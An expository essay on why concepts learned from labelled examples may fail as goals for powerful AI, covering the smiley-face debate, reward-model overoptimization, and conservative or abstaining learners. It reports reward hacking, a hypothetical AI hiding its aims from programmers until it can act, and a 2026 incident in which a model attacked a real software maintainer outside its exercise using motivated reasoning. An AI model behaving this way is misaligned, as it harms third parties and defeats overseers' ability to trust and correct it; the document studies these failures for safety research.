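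Even if the goal may refer only to physical properties of the object, the concept can still depend indirectly on the labeller. "Reflects light in a way that would convince this labeller" is a physical property, although an extremely complicated one, and it fits the labels better than being a strawberry does. Engineers might cap the complexity of the concept once the machine has learned it well enough, or watch for properties that belong in the model of the labeller. Both seem feasible for present-day systems, but any cap has to allow a description of real strawberries while ruling out a description of human eyesight.

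Arbital also suggests having the machine ask which concept the teacher meant. The machine would have to describe the alternatives in words or through detailed hypothetical cases, because testing an actual fake on the teacher would only show that it fools the teacher.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, treats giving examples as a form of reference, like pointing at something to teach a word to a person who doesn't speak the language. The listener tries to work out what the speaker had in mind, and doesn't conclude that the word means "whatever the finger points at". On this view, the learner should likewise treat the labels as evidence about the teacher's intentions and categories.

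This would reverse the effect of knowing more about people. A learner that only predicts labels uses its knowledge of the labeller to predict that she will press the button when she slips and falls, whereas one that interprets labels would use the same knowledge to disregard the press. The second learner could also recognise that she would have said "no" to the plastic strawberries if she had known what they were.

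Steiner doesn't offer a method for building such a learner. He looked for one in the philosophy of reference and found that it mostly covers how sentences refer to things, with little on how a listener works out what a speaker means. Engineers would also have to connect the learner's conclusions about what people mean to the goals it pursues. To decide that a press was a slip, the learner has to separate what the labeller wanted from what she did, and Mindermann and Armstrong showed that it can't do this from her behaviour alone.

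## The smiley-face argument and the replies to it

In 2001, Hibbard proposed a plan for teaching machines to value human happiness, which started a dispute over whether a learned concept can safely serve as a powerful machine's goal. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness. Engineers would then build the result into far more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce those machines' behaviour. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and would treat those predictions as values too.

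Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine might satisfy such values by filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that engineers able to build such a machine could also build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than any person and "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming an implementation too poor to make distinctions that people make easily.

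### Four premises

*Magical Categories* is Yudkowsky's answer to that reply. The argument has four premises, and some could be true even if others are false:

1. The training labels fit a concept that includes molecular smiley faces as well as one that excludes them.
2. Which concept is right depends on what the teacher values, and the examples may never have involved the values that matter.
3. A powerful machine will meet or create cases unlike the examples.
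4. Even a perfect concept of a smile would be the wrong goal.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with eleven labelled pictures. Three smiles are labelled positive, and the other eight pictures are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The machine later encounters eleven new things, including one ordinary smile, two galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. One concept includes only the ordinary smile among these, while another also includes the two molecular smiley faces. Both concepts fit all the training labels.

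Hibbard's point about trivial distinctions doesn't settle which concept the machine will adopt. Any program can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but even a machine that could detect every difference between a molecular smiley face and a human one would still have to determine whether those differences matter.

Yudkowsky uses the *Mona Lisa* to support the second premise. Someone sorting paintings would say that she is smiling, although she is only paint, but someone choosing what a powerful machine should produce would not count paint as a smile. Yudkowsky argues that because Hibbard already knows what the machine is for, he finds it obvious that molecular smiley faces don't count.

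New technology can also raise questions that no earlier example covers. The case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, became a public dispute over ending her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether ending her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case never affected how a picture was labeled.

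The third premise explains why problems might not show up in development. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing the people around it, so its behaviour looks good. One reader of the essay pointed out that if such a machine values every smile equally, those smiles hardly matter to it. Suppose it gets 1,000 a day for ten years. A factory that makes a billion molecular smiley faces a second would pass that total in four milliseconds. A machine that foresaw this would have a much stronger reason to please its programmers, because it would need to keep their trust until it could build the factory.

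On the fourth premise, Yudkowsky imagines a machine whose concept of a smile covers exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. Once the machine was powerful enough, it could wire a human face into a permanent smile and make copies of it.

### A wrong concept and a wrong goal

The molecular smiley face and the wired face are different failures, as the table shows.

| Case | Proxy: any smile-like shape | Perfect concept of a human smile | What Hibbard wanted |
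|---|---|---|---|
| Someone smiles because she is happy | in | in | in |
| Molecular smiley face | in | out | out |
| Face wired into a permanent smile | in | in | out |
| Someone is happy but not smiling | out | out | in |

A teacher who thought of molecular smiley faces could correct the proxy by labelling a few of them "not a smile". Correctly labelled examples of smiles can't rule out the wired face, because that face really is smiling, so the teacher would have to teach a different concept.

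Hibbard's plan was to recognise happiness from voices and body language as well as faces. A good recogniser of happiness would probably reject the wired face, but a machine that maximised happiness might keep people permanently drugged. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky told a story about programmers who try to fix such problems one at a time. Their machine, whose goal is to produce smiles, asks whether it may inject people with heroin, and they add a penalty for giving people drugs. It then plans to make people's brains produce their own opiates. By this time it can also predict that the programmers would object and change its goal, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring.

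Hibbard revised the plan in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might then mass-produce easily made imitations of programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness." As with the labeller's button, the machine would pursue the label instead of what the label was about.

### How search finds the errors

Suppose a learned concept of a smile wrongly accepts one candidate in a million. If engineers test it on 10,000 random candidates, they have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no errors. A machine that searches a billion candidates will find about a thousand errors.

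Whether those thousand false members do harm depends on how the machine chooses among the candidates it accepts. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is a real smile, which makes a million real ones among the billion candidates. If the machine picks an accepted candidate at random, it gets a false one about once in 1,000 tries. The odds are the same if it picks the candidate that needs the fewest resources, as long as false members tend to need as many as real ones. But a molecular smiley face takes far less material than a smiling person, so a machine that maximizes the number of smiles it makes from its resources will make only smiley faces. A narrower boundary would leave fewer false members for the machine to find.

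*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A language model answers a question in one of three ways, and a reward function scores the answer. The score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature.

- A good answer, which the model gives 49 per cent of the time, has a quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62.
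- A mediocre answer, also 49 per cent, has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48.
- A bad answer, 2 per cent, has a quality of 0.4 and a score of 0.64.

The score correctly ranks the two common answers, which make up 98 per cent of the model's output. Now suppose a program has the model write several drafts and submits the highest-scoring one. The table shows the average results.

| Drafts | Chance of submitting the bad answer | Average score | Average true quality |
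|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

With four drafts, the program mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. With more drafts, the bad answer appears more often, and the program picks it whenever it appears. The score rises with each row of the table, so someone who watched only the score would see no reason to stop adding drafts.

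Quality doesn't always rise and then fall in this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward is always too high by the same amount, it still ranks every answer correctly, so no amount of search does harm. Other kinds of error can make quality decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour bad answers among the top scorers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that the result depends on how accurate the reward is among the best answers, which averages over all answers can hide.

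### Measurements on learned reward models

Developers use learned concepts in this way when they train language models. They train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to get high scores from it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes too far. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and checked them against the gold model's score.

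One method was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. For both, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the original model's usual output, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *K*. For best-of-*n*,

*K* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

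With *d* = √*K*, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α measures how much real quality the proxy's score captures, and β measures how quickly its errors come to dominate. In the first formula, the gain is largest at *d* = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at about 150 answers and disappear at about 24 million.

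Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. Random noise can't easily explain the decline. If a proxy's errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy's score, but it would keep rising. The proxies must have had errors that broke at least one of these assumptions, such as a systematic preference for certain bad answers.

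When Gao and colleagues optimised a language model with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same *K*, and the gap between the two scores barely changed. This doesn't fit the simple expectation that a more capable system will exploit a proxy more, but they compared only two sizes, and neither model could plan ways to deceive its judge. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

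More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality. They proved that with *M* comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*).

The limit is how far the search is allowed to go when *K* is small, and how much information the comparisons provide when *K* is large. In an experiment, reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons chose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest gains fitted √ln *M* very closely, although ln *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models.

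If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln *M*, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons. The formula also suggests that the number of answers worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a teacher with few labels should allow only a little search.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions whose reward rose while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a prompt change that raised a model's score for matching the expected reasons from 23.1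 to 80.0 per cent, but the model was copying the expected wording and had become no more precise at identifying defects. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback can slow this kind of decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

None of these failures is a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied when one would follow. They consider a machine that judges only outcomes and is very good at achieving them. Random behaviour is fairly safe in their model, in the way that a robot with an untrained network just falls over. A machine that skilfully pursues a goal unrelated to human values does far worse. To make the machine's goal safe, the teacher has to supply at least

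*D*/*p* bits

of information about what people value. *D* depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and *p* is the chance of being able to achieve a given outcome, for whichever outcome is most achievable. The teacher has to divide by *p* because the machine needs other safe outcomes to fall back on when its first choice turns out to be impossible.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent the total could be millions or billions of terabytes. But the figure depends heavily on numbers nobody knows. If *D* were 2.3 bits and *p* one in a billion, the minimum would be about 290 megabytes, less than many training sets. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others. A second version lets the machine generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Language models generalise much more widely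 than that, so the theorems show how a catastrophe could come about, but not that these models are headed for one. The same paper proves that even a very poorly specified goal can be useful if the machine pursues it only weakly.

### Whether a capable machine would have the right concept

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, defended something like Hibbard's reply in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Legg expected a superintelligent machine to form deep abstractions, which would distinguish human smiles from tiny pictures of them.

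Yudkowsky agreed that the machine would detect the difference, but thought this didn't settle how it would classify what it saw. The smile of someone with half their face burned off is also unusual, but that doesn't show whether it counts. There is also no single deep abstraction behind any example. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and something people buy and sell. Yudkowsky added that if the machine did distinguish smiles from happiness, this would count against Hibbard's plan, because a machine that valued smiles would keep pursuing them.

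About sixteen years after the essay appeared, the AI-safety researcher Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, asked a language model about the molecular smiley face and reported that it answered correctly. Turner also thinks the essay relies too much on counting possible concepts. Knowing that concepts vastly outnumber examples is little help in predicting which concept a network will learn, and networks have turned out to have much better biases than Yudkowsky expected.

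Another reader objected that developers had trained the model to give answers people rate highly. Such a model would reject the molecular smiley face whatever its goals were, because people like that answer. But a model can't reliably give the answer people like unless it can predict what they would say. Turner's test is therefore good evidence that the model has the concept, but almost no evidence about what it would do if it could make smiley faces.

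Later results also weakened the essay's chess example. Yudkowsky mocked the idea that a program could learn to play well by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Programs such as AlphaZero later became extremely strong by training networks on games they played against themselves. Defenders of the essay reply that these programs also rely on searching ahead through possible moves.

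A related argument for optimism is that programs can now generate convincing pictures of faces, though one might once have feared that a learned concept of a face would leave out something important, such as the nose. In response, Soares proposed a different test, searching for the picture that a network rates as most face-like. One commenter explained the difference using a common training method, in which a generator produces pictures while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from photographs. The commenter predicted that if engineers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator, the generator would learn to make strange pictures that the discriminator accepted.

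The commenter had not tried this, but doctored images that fool recognition systems are a well-known problem. Another participant conceded the point about search but questioned whether it matters, because alignment may not require a judge that withstands an opponent of unlimited skill. The original claim was only that networks can learn complicated human concepts without omitting anything essential. Both sides could be right, because a program that produces typical faces stays close to its training examples, while a search for the highest score moves away from them.

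### Barnett's argument and the answers to it

In 2023, the discussion turned to human values in general. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should change the minds of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), particularly Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger. His reason was that GPT-4, when asked whether an outcome was good or bad, answered nearly as well as an average person.

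Many people took Barnett to mean that MIRI had expected machines not to understand human values. He explicitly denied this and distinguished three things:

- a machine that understands human values, but might lie about them or say nothing
- a function that people can consult, which reports how good any outcome is
- a machine that tries to bring about what the function rates highly

Barnett wrote that MIRI had always expected the first and that GPT-4 did little to show that the third was easy. His claim was about the second. He quoted Soares's earlier statement that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse's instruction leaves out most of what he cares about.

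Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that the difficulty had always been getting the right values into a machine's goals. Soares cited the summary of his paper on value learning, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Bensinger asked what people would gain by consulting an AI about their values when they could already consult one another. Barnett thought having the function in a computer would be much more useful.

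The record partly supports each side. Bensinger can point to many statements that understanding values would not be enough. But *Magical Categories* also says that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning that training data can't fully convey categories such as "good". If models can now learn to approximate that category well from human writing, then part of the difficulty described in 2008 was smaller than it looked. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

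The more important disagreement is about what the function has to do. Barnett thought it should be enough for the function to judge outcomes about as well as a person does. Soares replied that a model might know whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but that the hard part was finding something that would still be good if a very powerful machine optimised it. He added that people can't do that directly either, although careful people might manage it indirectly, for example by directing the machine to follow the judgements they would reach after long reflection. Barnett asked for a task of this kind that models would still fail by 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained only on data up to 1990 would not invent such indirect methods by itself.

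A model that judges outcomes is a learned reward model, so the experiments on reward models bear on this dispute. If people ask the model about ten plans that other people have proposed, its mistakes should be about as frequent as in testing. But if a machine searches a billion plans for the one the model rates highest, the model's rare mistakes could determine which plan is chosen. The same would be true of a human judge. Barnett's evidence is therefore much stronger for the first use than for the second.

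### A model that attacked while calling the attack harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's usual cyber safeguards were switched off, and it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

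During the incident, the model wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated, so the incident alone doesn't show that it recognised the attack as harmful and went ahead anyway. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), using replays in which a program simulated all responses from the outside world. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. In some replays the model carried on with its task, and in others the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

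After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

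Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, so "the model knows but doesn't care" is too simple a description of this behaviour. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a person who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards completing tasks, though they lack the information about that training to confirm it. If they are right, the goal affected how the model applied the concept of a real person while it worked, even though it applied the concept correctly when asked.

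Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in 8 per cent or less. Of the newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent hard to interpret too.

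### Which premises still hold

Today's models weaken the first premise most. Labels alone still can't rule out molecular smiley faces, but a model trained on human writing starts with more than labels, and the concept people mean is usually simple for it. The premise remains stronger for learners without that training and for concepts that human writing doesn't describe, such as what a lie looks like in a network's activations.

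The second premise is weaker where people have already reached a shared verdict and written it down, but it is as strong as ever for cases nobody has considered. For example, a model can predict what people would probably say about a new kind of life support, but its prediction may not match the verdict they would reach after thinking about it.

Better concepts do not remove the third premise. A more capable machine will meet more unfamiliar cases, and the reward-model experiments show that a search can find errors that ordinary testing misses. How much this matters depends on how hard the machine searches, which developers can partly limit.

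The fourth premise is still true of smiles, however well a machine recognises them. As a prediction, though, it holds only if the machine maximises a fixed goal. Developers now train language models with many different rewards, and Turner, among others, doubts that this produces systems that try to maximise reward. The Mythos 5 replays don't settle that question, but they show that a model can apply a concept correctly when asked about it and still fail to act on it during a long task, so asking a model what counts as harm is a poor substitute for watching what it does.

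## Narrower boundaries, abstention and questions to the user

A teacher who can't be sure which concept a learner has adopted can still limit the damage by having the learner stay close to its examples, decline to judge cases unlike them, or work out what else the teacher might have meant and ask. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, treats all three approaches as open research problems, and engineers have since tried some of them.

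### Narrow but still simple

Arbital explains narrower boundaries with numbers. A teacher says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits all seven labels, but it also includes −1 and 9^999, which are very unlike the examples. The bare list "3, 5, 13 and 19" includes nothing unfamiliar, but a learner that adopts it can never name a fifth member. A *conservative boundary* lies between these two, as a fairly simple rule that fits the examples and includes as few other cases as possible.

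How narrow a boundary to draw depends on how the learner weighs a rule's length against the number of cases it accepts. Suppose "odd" takes 5 bits to describe, "prime" takes 8, "from 3 to 19" takes 10, and each number on a list takes 7. The learner adds a penalty to the rule's length for each number up to 100 that the rule accepts, and it adopts the rule with the lowest total.

| Rule | Description | Numbers accepted up to 100 | Cheapest when the charge per number is |
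|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 5 bits | 50 | under 0.24 bits |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | 15 bits | 9 | 0.24 to 1.5 bits |
| Prime, from 3 to 19 | 18 bits | 7 | 1.5 to 3.3 bits |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 28 bits | 4 | over 3.3 bits |

The labels don't determine the penalty, so someone has to choose one that suits the use. If a learner with the rule "prime, from 3 to 19" has to produce a new member, it will answer 7, 11 or 17, each of which is correct under any of the first three rules. But if the teacher meant "odd" and wants all the numbers up to 100 sorted, the same learner will wrongly reject 43 of the 50 odd numbers.

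The size principle also favours narrower rules, but for another reason. If the four numbers were random members of the concept, they would favour "odd, from 3 to 19" over "odd" by a factor of (50/9)^4, or about 950 to 1. A conservative learner might keep to the narrower rule even when it thinks "odd" is more likely to be what the teacher meant, because wrongly accepting a case would do more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

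### Poisons that nobody listed

A narrower boundary might be worth the trouble when the teacher can't list everything to exclude. For example, a machine has seen five burritos and five other things, and has to make a sixth burrito. If the teacher adds a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, the machine might avoid botulinum but allow ricin. If the teacher adds ricin too, it might still allow radioactive iodine-131. The teacher would have to think of every poison. But the five good burritos contain no poison, so a rule that stays close enough to them excludes every poison, including the ones nobody thought of.

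A conservative machine can also reject many ordinary burritos. Suppose that besides toxins it measures 20 independent properties, such as weight and saltiness, and accepts a burrito only if every measurement lies within the range of its examples. With five examples, an ordinary new burrito has a 4/6 chance of falling within the range on one property, but only a (2/3)^20 chance, or about 3 in 10,000, of doing so on all 20. The machine would therefore reject nearly every real burrito. With 1,000 examples, it would accept 96 per cent. Conservatism thus requires many ordinary burritos instead of a list of poisons, which is usually a good trade because ordinary burritos are much easier to get.

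The stricter rule could be good enough for a machine that only has to make one burrito, as long as the machine can make one that meets it. Taylor and colleagues discuss a machine that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If it learns the simplest concept, it might make extremely tiny screwdrivers, because they are cheap. If it learns the narrowest, it might report that it can't make any, because it can measure its examples more precisely than it can copy them. For instance, it may not have the right shade of paint. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether there is a single natural notion of "conservative" between these extremes.

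A narrow boundary also has to be drawn around the right kind of thing. A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a good one, so Arbital proposes drawing the boundary around the objects the machine infers from its camera images rather than the images themselves.

Arbital extends the idea to plans. A conservative planner making a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could build a nanomachine to assemble one. If the only good plan included an unusual step, it could flag that step for a person to check. If the goal were smiles, conservatism would rule out molecular smiley faces, because only smiles on actual human heads would count. But a narrower boundary doesn't fix a wrong goal. Arbital concedes that the machine might still produce smiles by giving people heroin, an existing drug that does make people smile.

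A narrow boundary doesn't entirely remove the danger from search. A powerful enough machine will look for the most extreme case that still counts as conservative, and even a narrow concept may include a few dangerous cases. One idea discussed on Arbital is to have the machine treat a case as exceptional if it is the only conservative one with the special property the machine was searching for. The odd problem with this is that every event the machine plans has the special property of having been planned by the machine.

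### Is this only a penalty for false positives?

A reader of the Arbital page suggested that a conservative boundary is just a simple classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives, and that existing techniques ought to find one by default. Another reader wrote a formula in which false positives count 100 times as much as false negatives. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant partly to avoid false positives, so the description leaves out the important part, how to do it. If the examples are ambiguous in ways the teacher doesn't know about, the learner lacks the information to work out what the teacher meant, and it does best to accept only things very similar to the positive examples.

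The number example supports Yudkowsky. "Odd" makes no false positives on 4, 14 and 28, so its penalty is zero at any weight, and a learner using the reader's formula would still adopt it. The narrower rules win in the table only because the learner is penalized for accepting unlabelled numbers. A heavier penalty would help if the training set included negative examples that "odd" gets wrong, such as 9 or 21, but one such example would already rule out "odd" for an ordinary learner.

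### Cutoffs that people work to meet

A strict rule normally rejects some true members. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) studies a setting in which this drawback can disappear. The cases being classified are people who want to be accepted and can change themselves after they learn the rule.

Suppose students who score 60 or more on a test are ready for a course, and that studying can raise anyone's score by up to 10 points. The school doesn't know this threshold and has to estimate it from past students. If it announces a cutoff of 55, students with scores from 45 to 54 will study just enough to reach 55, and the school will admit them unprepared. If it announces 65, students with scores from 55 to 64 will study enough to reach 65, and all of them will be ready by then. The school makes no errors at any cutoff from 60 to 70. Sharma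 and Sun don't count the extra studying required by a higher cutoff as an error, although some students might.

In this setting even the bare list can work. Their memorisation rule accepts only the exact positive examples in the training data, much like the learner that repeated the labels of papayas it had seen. That learner failed because a papaya can't do anything about being rejected. A qualified person can move to the nearest accepted example. Suppose the qualified people fall into 100 equally common groups, and anyone can become like anyone else in the same group. The rule then needs at least one example from each group. A sample of

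100 × ln(100/0.01) ≈ 921

qualified people contains one from every group with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

In the same setting, wrongly accepting a single point can cause many people to be misclassified. In one of Sharma and Sun's examples, the correct rule accepts every point from ¼ to ¾ except one in between. The learner has to choose a rule of the same form, but its training data will almost certainly not include the excluded point, so it excludes a different one and accepts the one it should have rejected. In the worst case, everyone below ¼ then moves to that point, and the rule misclassifies at least a quarter of the population. The memorisation rule avoids this by accepting only points that were labelled positive in its training data. This protection depends on correct labels, because a weak student who got lucky on the test could become the example that everyone copies.

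All this holds only if people really change. If they only pretend to, the correct decision about them stays the same. If anyone can pretend to be anyone else, any rule that accepts at least one kind of person accepts everybody. Giving people more room to change helps the memorisation rule when they really improve, but generally causes more errors when they pretend.

A machine that keeps adjusting a burrito until it satisfies a rule is in a similar position to the students. If the rule applies to the food itself, the adjustments improve the burrito, and a stricter rule does little harm as long as the machine can meet it. But if the rule applies to the camera image, the machine can adjust the image instead, and it only has to find one that the rule accepts.

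### Declining to judge

A learner could also pass doubtful cases to a person. In a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), the learner keeps every candidate concept that fits the labels so far and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it says it doesn't know, and a person supplies the label. After the lesson that left five rules, it would classify 12 of the 16 kinds of object by itself and ask about a pumpkin.

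Each such question removes at least one candidate, so with a finite hypothesis space the learner asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions. With the full 82 rules, it may need to ask up to 81 questions to avoid all mistakes, whereas the halving algorithm makes at most six mistakes and so needs at most six corrections.

Taylor and colleagues point out two obstacles. Researchers know efficient KWIK methods only for simple hypothesis spaces, such as small finite sets. Also, one of the candidate hypotheses has to be right, or the learner may confidently repeat an error that all the candidates share. A version that relaxes this requirement can need exponentially more labels as the number of dimensions grows, even for linear rules.

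### A rule for unfamiliar cases

Jessica Taylor, the survey's lead author, also proposed a rule that doesn't need a list of candidate concepts. It compares how common a case was in training with how common it is when the system is in use.

Let *c*(*x*) be the cost of relying on a classifier's verdict about case *x*. Nobody knows this cost for a particular new case, but tests have shown that it averages at most 1 over the training distribution. Let *p*_train(*x*) and *p*_test(*x*) be the probabilities of *x* in training and in use, and let π(*x*) be the probability that the learner relies on the classifier when it meets *x*. The expected cost of relying on it is the sum, over all cases, of

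*p*_test(*x*) π(*x*) *c*(*x*).

The learner wants to keep this sum at or below some limit *d*, whatever the unknown costs turn out to be. The worst possibility is that all the cost falls on one case. If that case makes up 1 per cent of training, its cost could be as high as 100 and the average would still be 1. In general the cost could be 1/*p*_train(*x*), which makes the sum *p*_test(*x*)π(*x*)/*p*_train(*x*). Spreading the cost over several cases gives only a weighted average of such ratios, so it can't be worse than the largest of them. The sum therefore stays within the limit if no ratio exceeds *d*. Since the learner wants to use the classifier as often as that allows, the rule is

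π(*x*) = min(1, *d* *p*_train(*x*)/*p*_test(*x*)).

The table applies it to a classifier of smiles with *d* = 2. The probabilities are invented.

| Case | Share of training | Share in use | Chance of using the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smile | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Smile in dim light | 1% | 4% | 50% |
| Molecular smiley face | 1 in a trillion | 20% | 1 in 100 billion |

Molecular smiley faces make up a fifth of the cases in use because the machine is considering making them. Even if the classifier is completely certain that they are smiles, its certainty has no effect on the rule. If the machine expects to judge many cases, the expected number of smiley faces replaces *p*_test(*x*) in the formula. Making a billion of them would therefore lower each one's chance of getting through in proportion, and the expected number that get through would stay at 2 in a trillion.

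The best limit *d* depends on the loss from declining. A higher limit lets the learner use the classifier more often, but raises the worst-case loss from using it. If the loss from declining is *k* times the highest average loss the classifier could have in training, the total loss is lowest when the cases on which the learner sometimes declines make up 1/*k* of the training distribution.

The rule doesn't distinguish differences that matter from those that don't. If every case includes a date, new cases are all later than anything in training, so *p*_train(*x*) is zero and the learner abstains on all of them. An engineer can remove the date, but is then deciding which features count. Removing size as well would make a molecular smiley face much more similar to the training cases.

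The rule also needs accurate predictions of which cases will come up. If a machine predicts too few strange cases, it will rely too much on its classifier. The derivation assumes that earlier verdicts don't influence later cases, which is unlikely when the machine acts on its verdicts. The learner also handles a smile in dim light by tossing a coin, even though the smile is the same from one toss to the next. Taylor took this as a sign of some flaw in the approach.

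### Questions that halve the candidates

Each time the learner declines to classify a case, a person has to do some work, but a well-chosen question can make the answer useful for many later cases. If half the remaining candidates accept a case and half reject it, either answer eliminates half of them. A learner that starts with |*H*| candidates and can always find such a case has |*H*|/2^*q* left after *q* questions. It therefore needs about log₂|*H*| questions to narrow them to one, or about 20 for a million candidates. The halving algorithm has a similar limit on its mistakes, but this learner asks before it acts.

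*Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* describes when this fails. Suppose the intended concept is "burrito", and each of a million rivals differs from it on one case, a different one for each rival. Asking about one of those cases rules out only the rival that is wrong about it, so ruling them all out takes a million questions instead of 20. This is likely to happen whenever the hypothesis space includes all programs, because a program can always have one more exception added to it.

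A simplicity prior is a partial solution. If each exception takes 30 extra bits to describe, a million rivals together have about a thousandth of the weight of plain "burrito", and the learner could stop asking. The essay mentions this idea but doesn't claim that it works, and it might fail for poisons. "Burrito without botulinum toxin" also looks like "burrito" with a rare exception added, but here the teacher wants the longer rule.

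### Precise questions about the wrong concept

Even if each question lets the learner halve its candidate concepts, all the candidates may be versions of one mistaken idea. Arbital returns to the tank fable, in the version where every photograph with a tank is sunny and every one without is cloudy. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the learner would probably find it first. It might then generate random dot patterns of varying brightness and ask about each one. The person would keep saying no because none of the patterns contains a tank.

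Suppose the cloudy photographs have a brightness of up to 30 and the sunny ones start at 70. If the learner asks about the middle of the remaining range each time, it can place its boundary to within a third of a unit after seven questions. The questions are efficient and the answers are true, but the learner ends up with a precise rule about the weather because it never asks about a tank under a cloud.

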